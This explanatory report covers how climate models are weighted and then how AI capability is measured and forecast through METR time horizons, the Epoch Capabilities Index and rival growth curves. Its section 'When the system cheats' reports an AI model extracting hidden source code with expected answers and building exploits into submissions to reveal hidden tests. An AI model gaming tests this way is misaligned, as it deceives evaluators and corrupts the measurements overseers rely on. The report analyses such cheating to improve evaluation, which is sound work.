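The analyst picks one climate model and treats its output as the real world. Its simulated past serves as the observations, and its simulated future stays hidden. The analyst measures how far each of the other models is from that past, converts the distances into weights, and uses the weights to combine those models' projections. The analyst then checks whether the weighted projection is closer to the hidden future than an equal-weight projection is. Repeating the test with other models as the truth shows whether the result depends on which model was picked.

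Here is an invented example with two models, A and B, where A gets the larger weight because it matches the past warming.

| | Past warming | Future warming | Future change in local rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model treated as the truth | 0.8 °C | 3.0 °C | −5% |
| Model A | 0.8 °C | 2.9 °C | −20% |
| Model B | 1.3 °C | 4.5 °C | −4% |
| Equal weights | | 3.7 °C | −12% |
| Weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B | | 3.2 °C | −17% |

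The weights reduce the error for future warming from 0.7 to about 0.2 °C but increase the error for rainfall from 7 to about 12 percentage points. Model B warms too fast but gets the rainfall almost right.

Li, Zhang and Jiang (2023), in *What aspect of model performance is the most relevant to skillful future projection*, ran the test on summer temperatures in China. They used three models as the truth, one each with high, medium and low sensitivity. Each had been run 18 or 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, which let them separate a model's response to greenhouse gases from chance variations in its weather. They scored the other models on the simulated years 1971–2014 and checked the weighted projections against 2041–2060.

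Weights based on each model's past warming trend for China as a whole gave the best projections. Weights based on its average past climate, meaning how warm each part of the country usually was, did not improve the projections at all. Both methods used the same variable in the same country, but only the trend was a good indication of how the model responds to greenhouse gases. The trend at each grid point was also a poor basis for weighting, because chance variations obscure the signal over such small areas.

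The researchers then weighted the models by the real trend for China and projected 2.3 °C of summer warming by mid-century under a high-emissions scenario, about the same as with equal weights. The 5–95% range became 18% narrower, mostly because its upper end came down.

### "It depends"

*To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill* (McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu, 2024) is the most direct test of whether weights carry over to other quantities. The researchers weighted models by their skill in reproducing historical global temperature, then examined how the weights performed on three other quantities. They give their answer as "It depends" in the first sentence of the abstract.

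The weights reduced the error in regional temperature projections across most of the world, though in some regions the reduction was not significant. They also improved the projection of global average rainfall, but the researchers warn that its range could be too narrow. For regional rainfall, the weights reduced the error in some places but not others, so a utility that needs to know about rainfall in one catchment can't assume that the IPCC's weights will help.

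The result for global rainfall also seems to depend on the details of the method. In *Evaluating Constraints on Future Climate Change*, a 2022 poster on the same project, the researchers weighted models by their temperatures from 1979 to 2014 and found no improvement in rainfall projections. They planned to improve the weighting scheme, and by 2024 the finding for global rainfall had changed.

A likely physical reason for the pattern is that global rainfall increases as the planet warms, while rainfall in one region also depends on shifts in winds and storm tracks, on which models with the same global warming can disagree. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that across the ensemble, projected warming $X$ and projected rainfall change $Y$ follow a straight-line relationship with correlation $r$, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. If a filter on warming multiplies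 the variance of $X$ by $k$, the variance of $Y$ becomes

$$\sigma_Y^2\left[1-r^2(1-k)\right].$$

If the filter halves the standard deviation of warming, $k$ is 0.25. The standard deviation of the rainfall projections then falls by 37% if the correlation is 0.9, but by only 3% if it is 0.3. With no correlation, it stays the same, and the utility has fewer models to use. If the models were independent, losing 40% of them would raise the standard error of the average rainfall projection by 29%.

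This calculation assumes that the relationship between warming and rainfall across the models also holds in the real climate. The imperfect-model test has the same limitation, because its "truth" is always another model. If every model leaves out a process that will matter in a warmer world, the weights can pass every round of the test and still fail in reality. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it, because there is little reason to expect weights that can't improve rainfall projections in a world built from similar models to improve them in the real one.

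### Penalties for near-copies

The test can also be too easy if the ensemble contains a close relative of the model treated as the truth. The relative will match both that model's simulated past and its withheld future, so the weights will look better than they are. Close relatives are common, because modelling centres share code and some submit several versions of one model. *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments* (Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti, 2017) reports that over 25 institutions had contributed to CMIP5, with potentially more than 100 models, many of them minor variants.

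Near-copies of a model distort an average even when the models aren't weighted by performance. If a centre submits the same model twice, it counts twice. Sanderson and colleagues wanted to avoid this when weighting models for a US national climate assessment. Ideally, adding a duplicate or a poor model should change the ensemble's projection as little as possible.

They first measured how much the models differed from each other. For each of 12 quantities, including average rainfall, surface pressure and the temperature of the coldest night, they computed the root-mean-square difference between every pair of models over the United States and most of Canada. They treated the observations as one more model, so the same table gave both each model's error and its distance from the other models. They then rescaled the 12 sets of distances and added them with equal weight.

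Li and colleagues used a widely adopted formula from this line of work. It gives model $i$ a weight proportional to

$$w_i\propto\frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}},$$

where $D_i$ is the model's distance from the observations and $S_{ij}$ is its distance from model $j$. The numerator rewards a good fit, and the denominator counts near-copies. If a model has no close relatives, the denominator is about 1. If it has one exact copy, $S_{ij}$ is 0 and the denominator is 2, so the model and its copy each get half the weight that one of them would get alone. Three models that fit equally well, two of them identical, would get weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

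The analyst still has to choose $\sigma_D$, which controls how sharply a model's weight falls as its fit worsens. If it is very small, nearly all the weight goes to a few models. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, a June 2026 preprint by Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, describes how Brunner and co-authors used the imperfect-model test to set it. To guard against overconfidence, they chose the smallest value at which the weighted ensemble's 10–90% range still contained the pretend truth more than 80% of the time.

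In the US assessment, weighting models for skill and penalising copies had only a moderate effect on projected temperature and rainfall, partly because the two adjustments offset each other. Weighting more aggressively for skill, or by measures chosen for a particular purpose, had a larger effect on how certain the ensemble's projections appeared.

### When weights do more harm than good

Using the formula means choosing two settings and scoring a list of quantities, all from one short historical record. *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections* (Weigel, Knutti and colleagues, 2010) draws on seasonal forecasting, where centres can check their models against decades of past seasons. One of its examples, described in Weigel's *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, used two systems that forecast summer temperatures a month ahead. The equal-weight average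 of the two had substantially more skill than either system alone. Weights fitted to 40 years of past forecasts improved it further, but weights fitted to fewer than 20 years did worse than equal weights.

This is the estimation noise behind the forecast combination puzzle, and long-term climate projection has far less data to overcome it. Seasonal forecasters see a new outcome every year, but climate modellers must wait half a century to check a forecast for the 2070s. Modellers have also used the historical observations to adjust their models, so a good fit to them is weaker evidence than it seems.

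Weigel thinks a third difficulty is more serious. Approximations that work well in today's climate may fail in a warmer one, and processes that are small now, such as the release of carbon from soils and oceans, may become important. He cites several studies that found only a weak relationship between how well models simulate the present climate and what they project.

The 2026 preprint describes a more favourable consensus. Grusdt and colleagues say that climate scientists now widely accept the need for weights that account for both performance and independence. Their own concern is with how analysts calculate them. Most methods score each model separately, while others choose the weights that make the combined projection fit best. (Climate scientists often call the second approach Bayesian model averaging, although it is closer to what statisticians call stacking.)

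The researchers compared the two approaches on a pair of artificial models with equal overall error. One was perfect in the western half of the world and the other in the eastern half, so the best weights were half each. The researchers then added copies of one model. When they scored each model separately, the unduplicated model's weight fell to one divided by the number of models, or about 0.09 with ten copies of the other. When they scored the combination, its weight stayed at about a half and the copies shared the rest, without any separate penalty for duplication.

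Scoring the combination can make a projection look more certain than it is. An average of several models is rarely as extreme as the most extreme one, so a set of different weighted averages covers a narrower range than the models themselves. With 38 CMIP6 models, the range of the individual models was on average 1.36 times as wide as the range of weighted averages drawn before the researchers used any evidence about climate sensitivity. Averaging alone had removed about a quarter of the apparent uncertainty. The researchers therefore ask analysts to publish the projection before and after adding the evidence, so that readers can see how much of the narrowing comes from the evidence.

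They also chose weights to match the best evidence on ECS, then checked the weighted ensemble against observed temperatures from 1950 to 2014. Its error was only 0.4% lower than with equal weights, although the weights noticeably reduced projected warming by 2100. Past temperatures were a weak test of the weights because sensitivity had little influence on warming over the historical period, while it has much more over the coming century. The case for these weights therefore rests on the separate evidence about sensitivity and on the physics that connects it to future warming.

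### Adequate for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker's work suggests that hot models should be judged by whether they are adequate for particular purposes, rather than as good or bad overall. Another philosopher, Lloyd, had argued that climate models gain support when their output fits observations. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, Parker (2009) replied that a good fit can support only the claim that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A hot model might be a good guide to rainfall in a world 2 °C warmer but a poor guide to the year the world reaches that temperature.

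Parker says this shift may sound trivial but makes evaluation considerably harder. The utility needs a reason to think that whatever a model got right in the past will also determine rainfall in its catchment, so it cannot just look up a single ranking of climate models. Knutti and colleagues (2017) describe the same difficulty for scientists, who can easily measure the gap between simulated and observed rainfall but do not know, or agree on, how to turn that gap into a measure of how good a model's projections are.

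The response to the hot models fits Parker's view fairly well. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract, points out that scientists excluded some models or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. If they have the data, scientists can also weight models for a specific purpose. Debeire, Bock and colleagues recently did this for rainfall over land, scoring each model on whether it reproduced the network of causes and effects found in historical climate data.

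The blog post *How to judge a model beauty contest?* objects that screening models by sensitivity doesn't explain why models built on physics run too hot. Climate models can't represent individual clouds, so they use approximate formulas with adjustable coefficients, which developers tune to match observations. A poor cloud formula with many coefficients can cancel errors elsewhere in the model, letting it reproduce recent warming very well, while a better formula that is harder to tune may fit less well. The errors may no longer cancel in a different climate, so the screening could have kept the wrong model.

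The post also warns that if everyone screens on one number, developers will tune their models to pass, and the number will become a worse measure of the quality of the physics. It suggests requiring a minimum standard on several measures, with no extra credit for exceeding it. This would reduce the pressure to overtune, but it wouldn't help a user whose decision depends on a quantity that none of the measures cover.

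But planners need numbers before anyone has worked out what is wrong with the cloud formulas, and without the filter many would use the plain average. The post itself accepts the filter as a stopgap. In interviews for Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem*, Hausfather and the climate researcher Enrico Scoccimarro say the choice of models depends on the question. Scoccimarro uses as many models as possible, compared at equal warming, to study what a given amount of warming does to extreme weather, but he would use a narrower set to tell somebody what to expect by a given date.

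The hot models are also useful for planning for the worst case. Hausfather and his co-authors still put the chance of an ECS above 5 °C at more than 5%, and they recommend the high-sensitivity models for studying that possibility. The water utility could therefore size its reservoir using models within the likely range, then use the hot ones to check whether the dam would survive if that range turned out to be wrong.

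## How METR turns task results into a time horizon

Each of the official's two trend lines starts from a different evaluation model's estimates. The best-known evaluation model belongs to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR expresses an AI system's capability as a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the system completes tasks of that length at a stated success rate. METR expects a system with a 50% horizon of five hours to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The system usually finishes them much sooner.

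### From test results to a curve

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions as the AI system, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on a value from an expert instead.

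The AI system then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length $t$:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}.$$

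The fit chooses the two parameters, $h$ and $\beta$, that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families, so that 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. The parameter $h$ is the 50% horizon, and the slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Put another way, the odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is

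$$h_{80}=h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's late-2025 estimates of the model's 50% horizon (4 hours 49 minutes) and 80% horizon (27 minutes). The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, so $\beta=\ln 4/\ln 10.7\approx0.585$. With that slope, the curve predicts a success rate of 71% on one-hour tasks and 28% on 24-hour tasks. If $\beta$ were 1 and the 50% horizon were the same, the 80% horizon would be 72 minutes and the predicted success rate on 24-hour tasks would be 17%.

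### How easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones

The curve has only two parameters, so changing its shape at one end also changes it at the other. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of its method, METR warned that the 80% horizon is therefore not fully independent of the 50% one. If a system improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the system's 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on short tasks. According to the note, a more flexible curve would be better, but METR had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

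METR showed in a second note, in March 2026, that the 50% horizon has the same problem in reverse. Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model on this measure, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. It occasionally failed very short tasks. Such failures would be almost impossible under a steep logistic curve, so the fitted curve was shallow. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

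METR wrote the March note after finding a mistake of its own that also made the curves too shallow. Its software had included a regularisation term, a penalty on $\beta^2$ meant to keep estimates from becoming extreme. Most of the evidence about a strong system comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a shallower curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

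### Other curves, same data

METR then fitted several alternatives. Some kept the logistic shape but gave every AI system the same slope, or capped the success rate at 99.5% to allow for lapses on easy tasks. One version with the cap also let repeated attempts at a task share a common success rate. Others replaced the logistic with a Cauchy curve, which has much thicker tails, or a Weibull curve, which treats failure like death in a survival study. METR also tried minimising squared error instead of maximising likelihood, and it used four methods that assume little about the curve's shape: local regression, a monotone spline, isotonic regression and a rolling average.

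For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. The alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The table gives four of the fits in hours. (The uncorrected figures in the last three rows follow from METR's published percentage changes.)

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon, corrected for noisy task lengths |
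|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 1.3 | 7.1 |
| Logistic, one slope for all systems | 8.4 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 1.1 | 6.8 |

The last column corrects for errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest listed times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction brings the four curves much closer together, but METR is very unsure of it and could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

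METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. When it dropped the 34 tasks with public descriptions and solutions, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's confidence intervals account for task choice by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

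The official needs to know how far these differences move a predicted date. If horizons double every four months and the trend keeps its slope, an estimate that is too high by a factor of $k$ brings the date forward by $4\log_2 k$ months. The factor of 1.5 between curves shifts the date by a little over two months, and the two ends of Opus 4.6's interval give dates about 15 months apart.

### Fourteen tasks

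*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, examined the original suite of about 170 tasks. Only 14 of them were between one and four hours long, yet the leading systems' horizons rose from about one hour to over four during 2025. Solving one or two more of these 14 tasks could raise a system's horizon noticeably. The tasks' topics were public, and many of the 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which developers were training their models to do anyway.

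Just six tasks lowered the estimated horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR first published its method in March 2025. The model succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It had failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The post's author suspected that most of the six were cybersecurity contests and that Anthropic had avoided training on such material for safety reasons. If so, a gap in one subject lowered an estimate that people read as a measure of general ability.

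Repeated attempts don't make up for a shortage of tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An analyst therefore learns much less from eight attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of eight tasks.

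METR staff replied in the comments under the post. One, speaking personally, showed that even a crude straight-line fit to each model's results produced exponential growth in horizons, so the logistic shape was not responsible for the trend. Another, who co-wrote the original METR paper, disputed some of the post's claims but listed the limited number and range of tasks among his main reasons for caution. He then wrote the January note, arguing that the important result was always the long-run growth rate, not the exact horizon of any one model. That is a fair defence of the trend, but an official who wants to know whether today's systems have already passed a danger line also needs to know those systems' horizons.

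In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what this suite could measure too, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Measuring against people

All the estimates so far use a fixed success rate. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that this is the wrong standard for predicting when AI will match people, because people also fail more often as tasks get harder. METR's human testers succeeded only 50% of the time on 98-minute tasks. The post proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which the AI system is more reliable than those testers.

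To find it, the analyst fits a logistic curve to the people's results as well, with a horizon $h_H$ and a slope $\beta_H$, and looks for the length $t^*$ at which the two curves cross:

$$\ln t^*=\frac{\beta\ln h-\beta_H\ln h_H}{\beta-\beta_H}.$$

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes, but people's success rate falls more slowly than GPT-5's as tasks get longer. The two success curves crossed at about 4.5 hours, with people doing better on tasks longer than that.

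For Claude Opus 4.5, the curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The model's slope of 0.40 (in the post's units) was almost the same as the people's 0.38, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. These rounded slopes give about 240 billion minutes. If the model's slope were 0.41, the result would be about 260 million minutes, roughly a thousandth as much.

The post warns against taking the figure literally and recalculates it for stronger human testers. METR had played down its human success rates because the testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If people could complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, rather than the 22% predicted by the fitted curve, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would be 35.9 minutes. That is slightly below the 39.4 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was far behind Opus 4.5 in the original calculation.

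An employer deciding whether to replace contractors might reasonably want a comparison with people, if someone collects better human data. The official's decision depends on whether an attack would succeed, so an absolute success rate seems more useful there.

### When the system cheats

In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

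| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. At a doubling time of four months, the gap between the lowest and highest equals about a year and a half of progress, far more than the difference made by the choice of curve. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it was not a neutral compromise.

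How to count cheating depends on what the estimate is for. A company that wants software written to specification should count it as failure. The choice is less clear for the official, because a system that finds a hole in its test environment has shown some of the skill an attacker needs, though against a target that nobody was defending. It hasn't shown that it could finish the long programming task it avoided.

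METR still had to judge the risk, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That was probably sensible, but because the conclusion rests partly on the trend, it isn't independent evidence that the trend has continued.

### What could validate one estimate over another

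In the March note, METR tested the rival curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting each system's results on it. The logistic curve with one slope for all systems did best on both squared error and the logarithmic score. By that standard, 8.4 hours was a better estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon than 12 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian went further and replaced the straight-line relationship between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve shared by all the AI systems. They tested two versions against the common-slope logistic on 12 measures, which combined four scores with three ways of weighting tasks. One of the scores depends only on the estimated horizon. At the 50% level, it adds a penalty of half a point for every failure on a task shorter than the system's estimated horizon and every success on a longer one. Both versions had better average scores than the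 logistic on all 12 measures.

Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. But much of the gain in accuracy came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are years behind current ones. There is also no particular reason to expect the curve to stay straight beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

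Held-out tasks can't settle the other disputes. METR has to decide whether cheating counts as success before it can score a prediction of success. The fixed and human-relative horizons can be different points on the same curve for the AI system, in which case choosing between them doesn't change the predictions about its held-out results.

Results on other kinds of task are mixed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's logistic with an exponential-decay curve on Project Euler's mathematical programming problems and found that the two ranked models similarly and gave similar horizons. But METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. On a broad range of economically relevant tasks, Mertens and co-authors found that the time people need poorly predicts whether an AI system will succeed, a result that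 Nguyen and Fithian cite. For such tasks, a horizon in human hours may mean very little, whichever curve produced it.

Real work differs from METR's suite in other ways. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. In an attack on a defended network, people work against the intruder, and one mistake can expose the whole attack. METR has also found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the overall quality of their work than when automatic tests score it.

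*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When AI models designed new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. These results suggest that time horizons based on automatically scored tasks overstate ability on tasks that require judgement, though the results still come from tests that METR set.

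METR has also used a real project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and people would achieve equal improvements. Estimates for six models ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress but the newer GPT-5.5 did, which fits the general direction of the time horizons. But one project with results in dollars can't show whether 8 or 12 hours is the better estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR's experiment on how much AI speeds up working developers might have been a more direct check, but developers' choices about taking part biased the sample. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying the data are "only very weak evidence" for the size of any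 speed-up.

Companies' records of their own AI use are the closest available check on time horizons for real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real tasks than METR's chart does. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at the 80% level grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend predicted. With records of individual tasks, an analyst could check which curve best predicts where the systems succeed and fail. The official would still have to assume that this curve also holds for attacks, because the records cover research inside an AI company, where nobody is trying to keep the system out.

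## Choosing a growth curve for AI capabilities

An evaluation model gives the official a score for each AI system. To forecast a date from those scores, the official has to draw a curve through them and extend it. Different growth curves through the same estimates can move the date by years, and some never reach the danger line. The choice of how to fit Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had a smaller effect, moving a forecast date by a few months.

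### What each curve implies

Forecasters usually plot the logarithm of the time horizon, because exponential growth then appears as a straight line. In the table, $y$ is the number of times the horizon has doubled after $t$ years. In this invented example, every curve starts from a 12-hour horizon that is doubling every four months, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Curve | Formula for $y$ | Horizon after 1 year | Horizon after 3 years |
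|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $3t$ | 96 hours | 3 working years |
| Two joined lines | $3t$, then $3+1.5(t-1)$ after year 1 | 96 hours | 768 hours |
| Quadratic | $3t+0.5t^2$ | 136 hours | 70 working years |
| Power law | $1.155\,[(t+3)^{1.5}-3^{1.5}]$ | 113 hours | 12 working years |
| Hyperbola | $48/(4-t)-12$ | 192 hours | Over 400 million working years |
| Saturating curve | $5(1-e^{-0.6t})$ | 57 hours | 217 hours |

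After one year, the longest horizon is a little over three times the shortest. After three years, the shortest is about five weeks of work and the longest is far longer than humans have existed.

A power law accelerates if its exponent is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. A hyperbola reaches infinity on a fixed date, here in four years. Nobody expects an infinite horizon, so the formula must stop holding before then. The saturating curve approaches a ceiling, here 384 hours.

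An analyst can also fit separate lines to two groups of AI models, with a jump between the lines. The forecast then extends the newer group's line, so it behaves like a single straight-line forecast until the trend changes again.

### How the ECI is built

Time horizons come from one suite of tasks, while the ECI combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 of them and counts 264 AI models with scores. The models haven't all taken the same benchmarks, so a simple average would reward those that took the easy ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a solution from educational testing, item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

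$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all of these together. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 (invented values), models with an ECI of 140, 150 and 160 should score 27%, 50% and 73%. Models that have taken both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, which links early models to recent ones that never took the same tests.

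Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts scores for lucky guesses and known errors in the questions. It takes each model's best result across settings and drops models with fewer than four scores. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A straight line in the ECI therefore means that the log odds of success rise at a steady rate. The line is straight partly because of the formula chosen. Another formula could predict the same benchmark scores but stretch the top of the scale, which would turn the line into a curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting sudden accelerations as one use of the index, but an acceleration on this scale is stronger evidence if it also appears on other scales.

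### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for an acceleration on four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools

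The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. These were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that could bend once, a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. (Reasoning models work through a problem in a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer. On METR's measure, which is already a logarithm, the exponential means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.)

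They compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, adding one observation at a time. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for METR, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. At each step they calculated the RMSE for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They had chosen the six-month error as the main measure in advance, and they selected the curve with the lowest average six-month error.

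The researchers also checked whether the top-ranked curve depended on how they prepared the data. One version used only AI models that set a new record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two more converted the records into daily values, so that a burst of releases wouldn't count as faster progress. They then removed single models, or blocks of days, and repeated the ranking. A curve joined the set of best performers if it beat the overall top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. This is a rough check of stability and, unlike the model confidence set, has no guaranteed error rate.

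Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line from 2023 onwards. The best curve across those three used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

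WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting best. Developers have not trained their models for its restricted setting, which may explain the difference. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a bend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converted WeirdML results into time horizons and found that one curve fitted well from June 2023 to February 2026, doubling roughly every five months. That is close to METR's recent rate, so a steady trend on WeirdML doesn't mean slow progress. However, a language model estimated the human times used in that analysis.

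The four measures are less independent than they look. Epoch AI currently lists METR's time horizons, WeirdML and some of the mathematics benchmarks as inputs to the ECI. The three measures that accelerated also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on other tasks.

The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. An analyst in June 2024 could not have drawn a line for reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first ones that September. Although the expanding windows produce many error scores, only three non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and the comparison in April 2026.

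All eight curves also assume that growth is steady, speeds up or switches from one straight line to another. The researchers did not include a saturating curve, and they constrained the quadratic so it could not slow down. Their comparison is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but they did not test whether progress will level off.

### A bend without an agreed date

Knowing why progress sped up would help the official judge how long the faster pace will last. Reasoning models are an obvious explanation, but the timing doesn't clearly fit. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, while the growth rate of METR's time horizons rose by 40% that October.

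*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also compared one line with two joined lines on METR's data, using a score that penalises extra parameters. It refitted the lines repeatedly, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median date of the bend was late April 2024, and 90% of the dates fell between the start of 2023 and mid-May 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model in the data, came out months later, and several models without reasoning were already on the faster trend. But when the author split the models by whether they used reasoning instead of by date, the two groups followed different lines, which the author took as good evidence that reasoning was responsible for the change.

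METR's scale may also make the date harder to determine. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, the leading systems' horizons passed through the range of 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that a horizon in this range can rise quickly with little improvement in ability.

*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. *METR Time Horizons* therefore forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. If this is right, extending the newer line to 2030 would give dates that are too early, even though that line did best in Epoch AI's six-month test.

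### The Bayesian reanalysis

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted the growth curve and the task results together, instead of estimating horizons first and drawing a curve through them afterwards. It used a form of item response theory in which the probability that AI model $m$ completes task $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the task's difficulty, and $a_i$ measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human time, plus a random amount for each task. Ability follows a curve over time, plus a random amount for each AI model.

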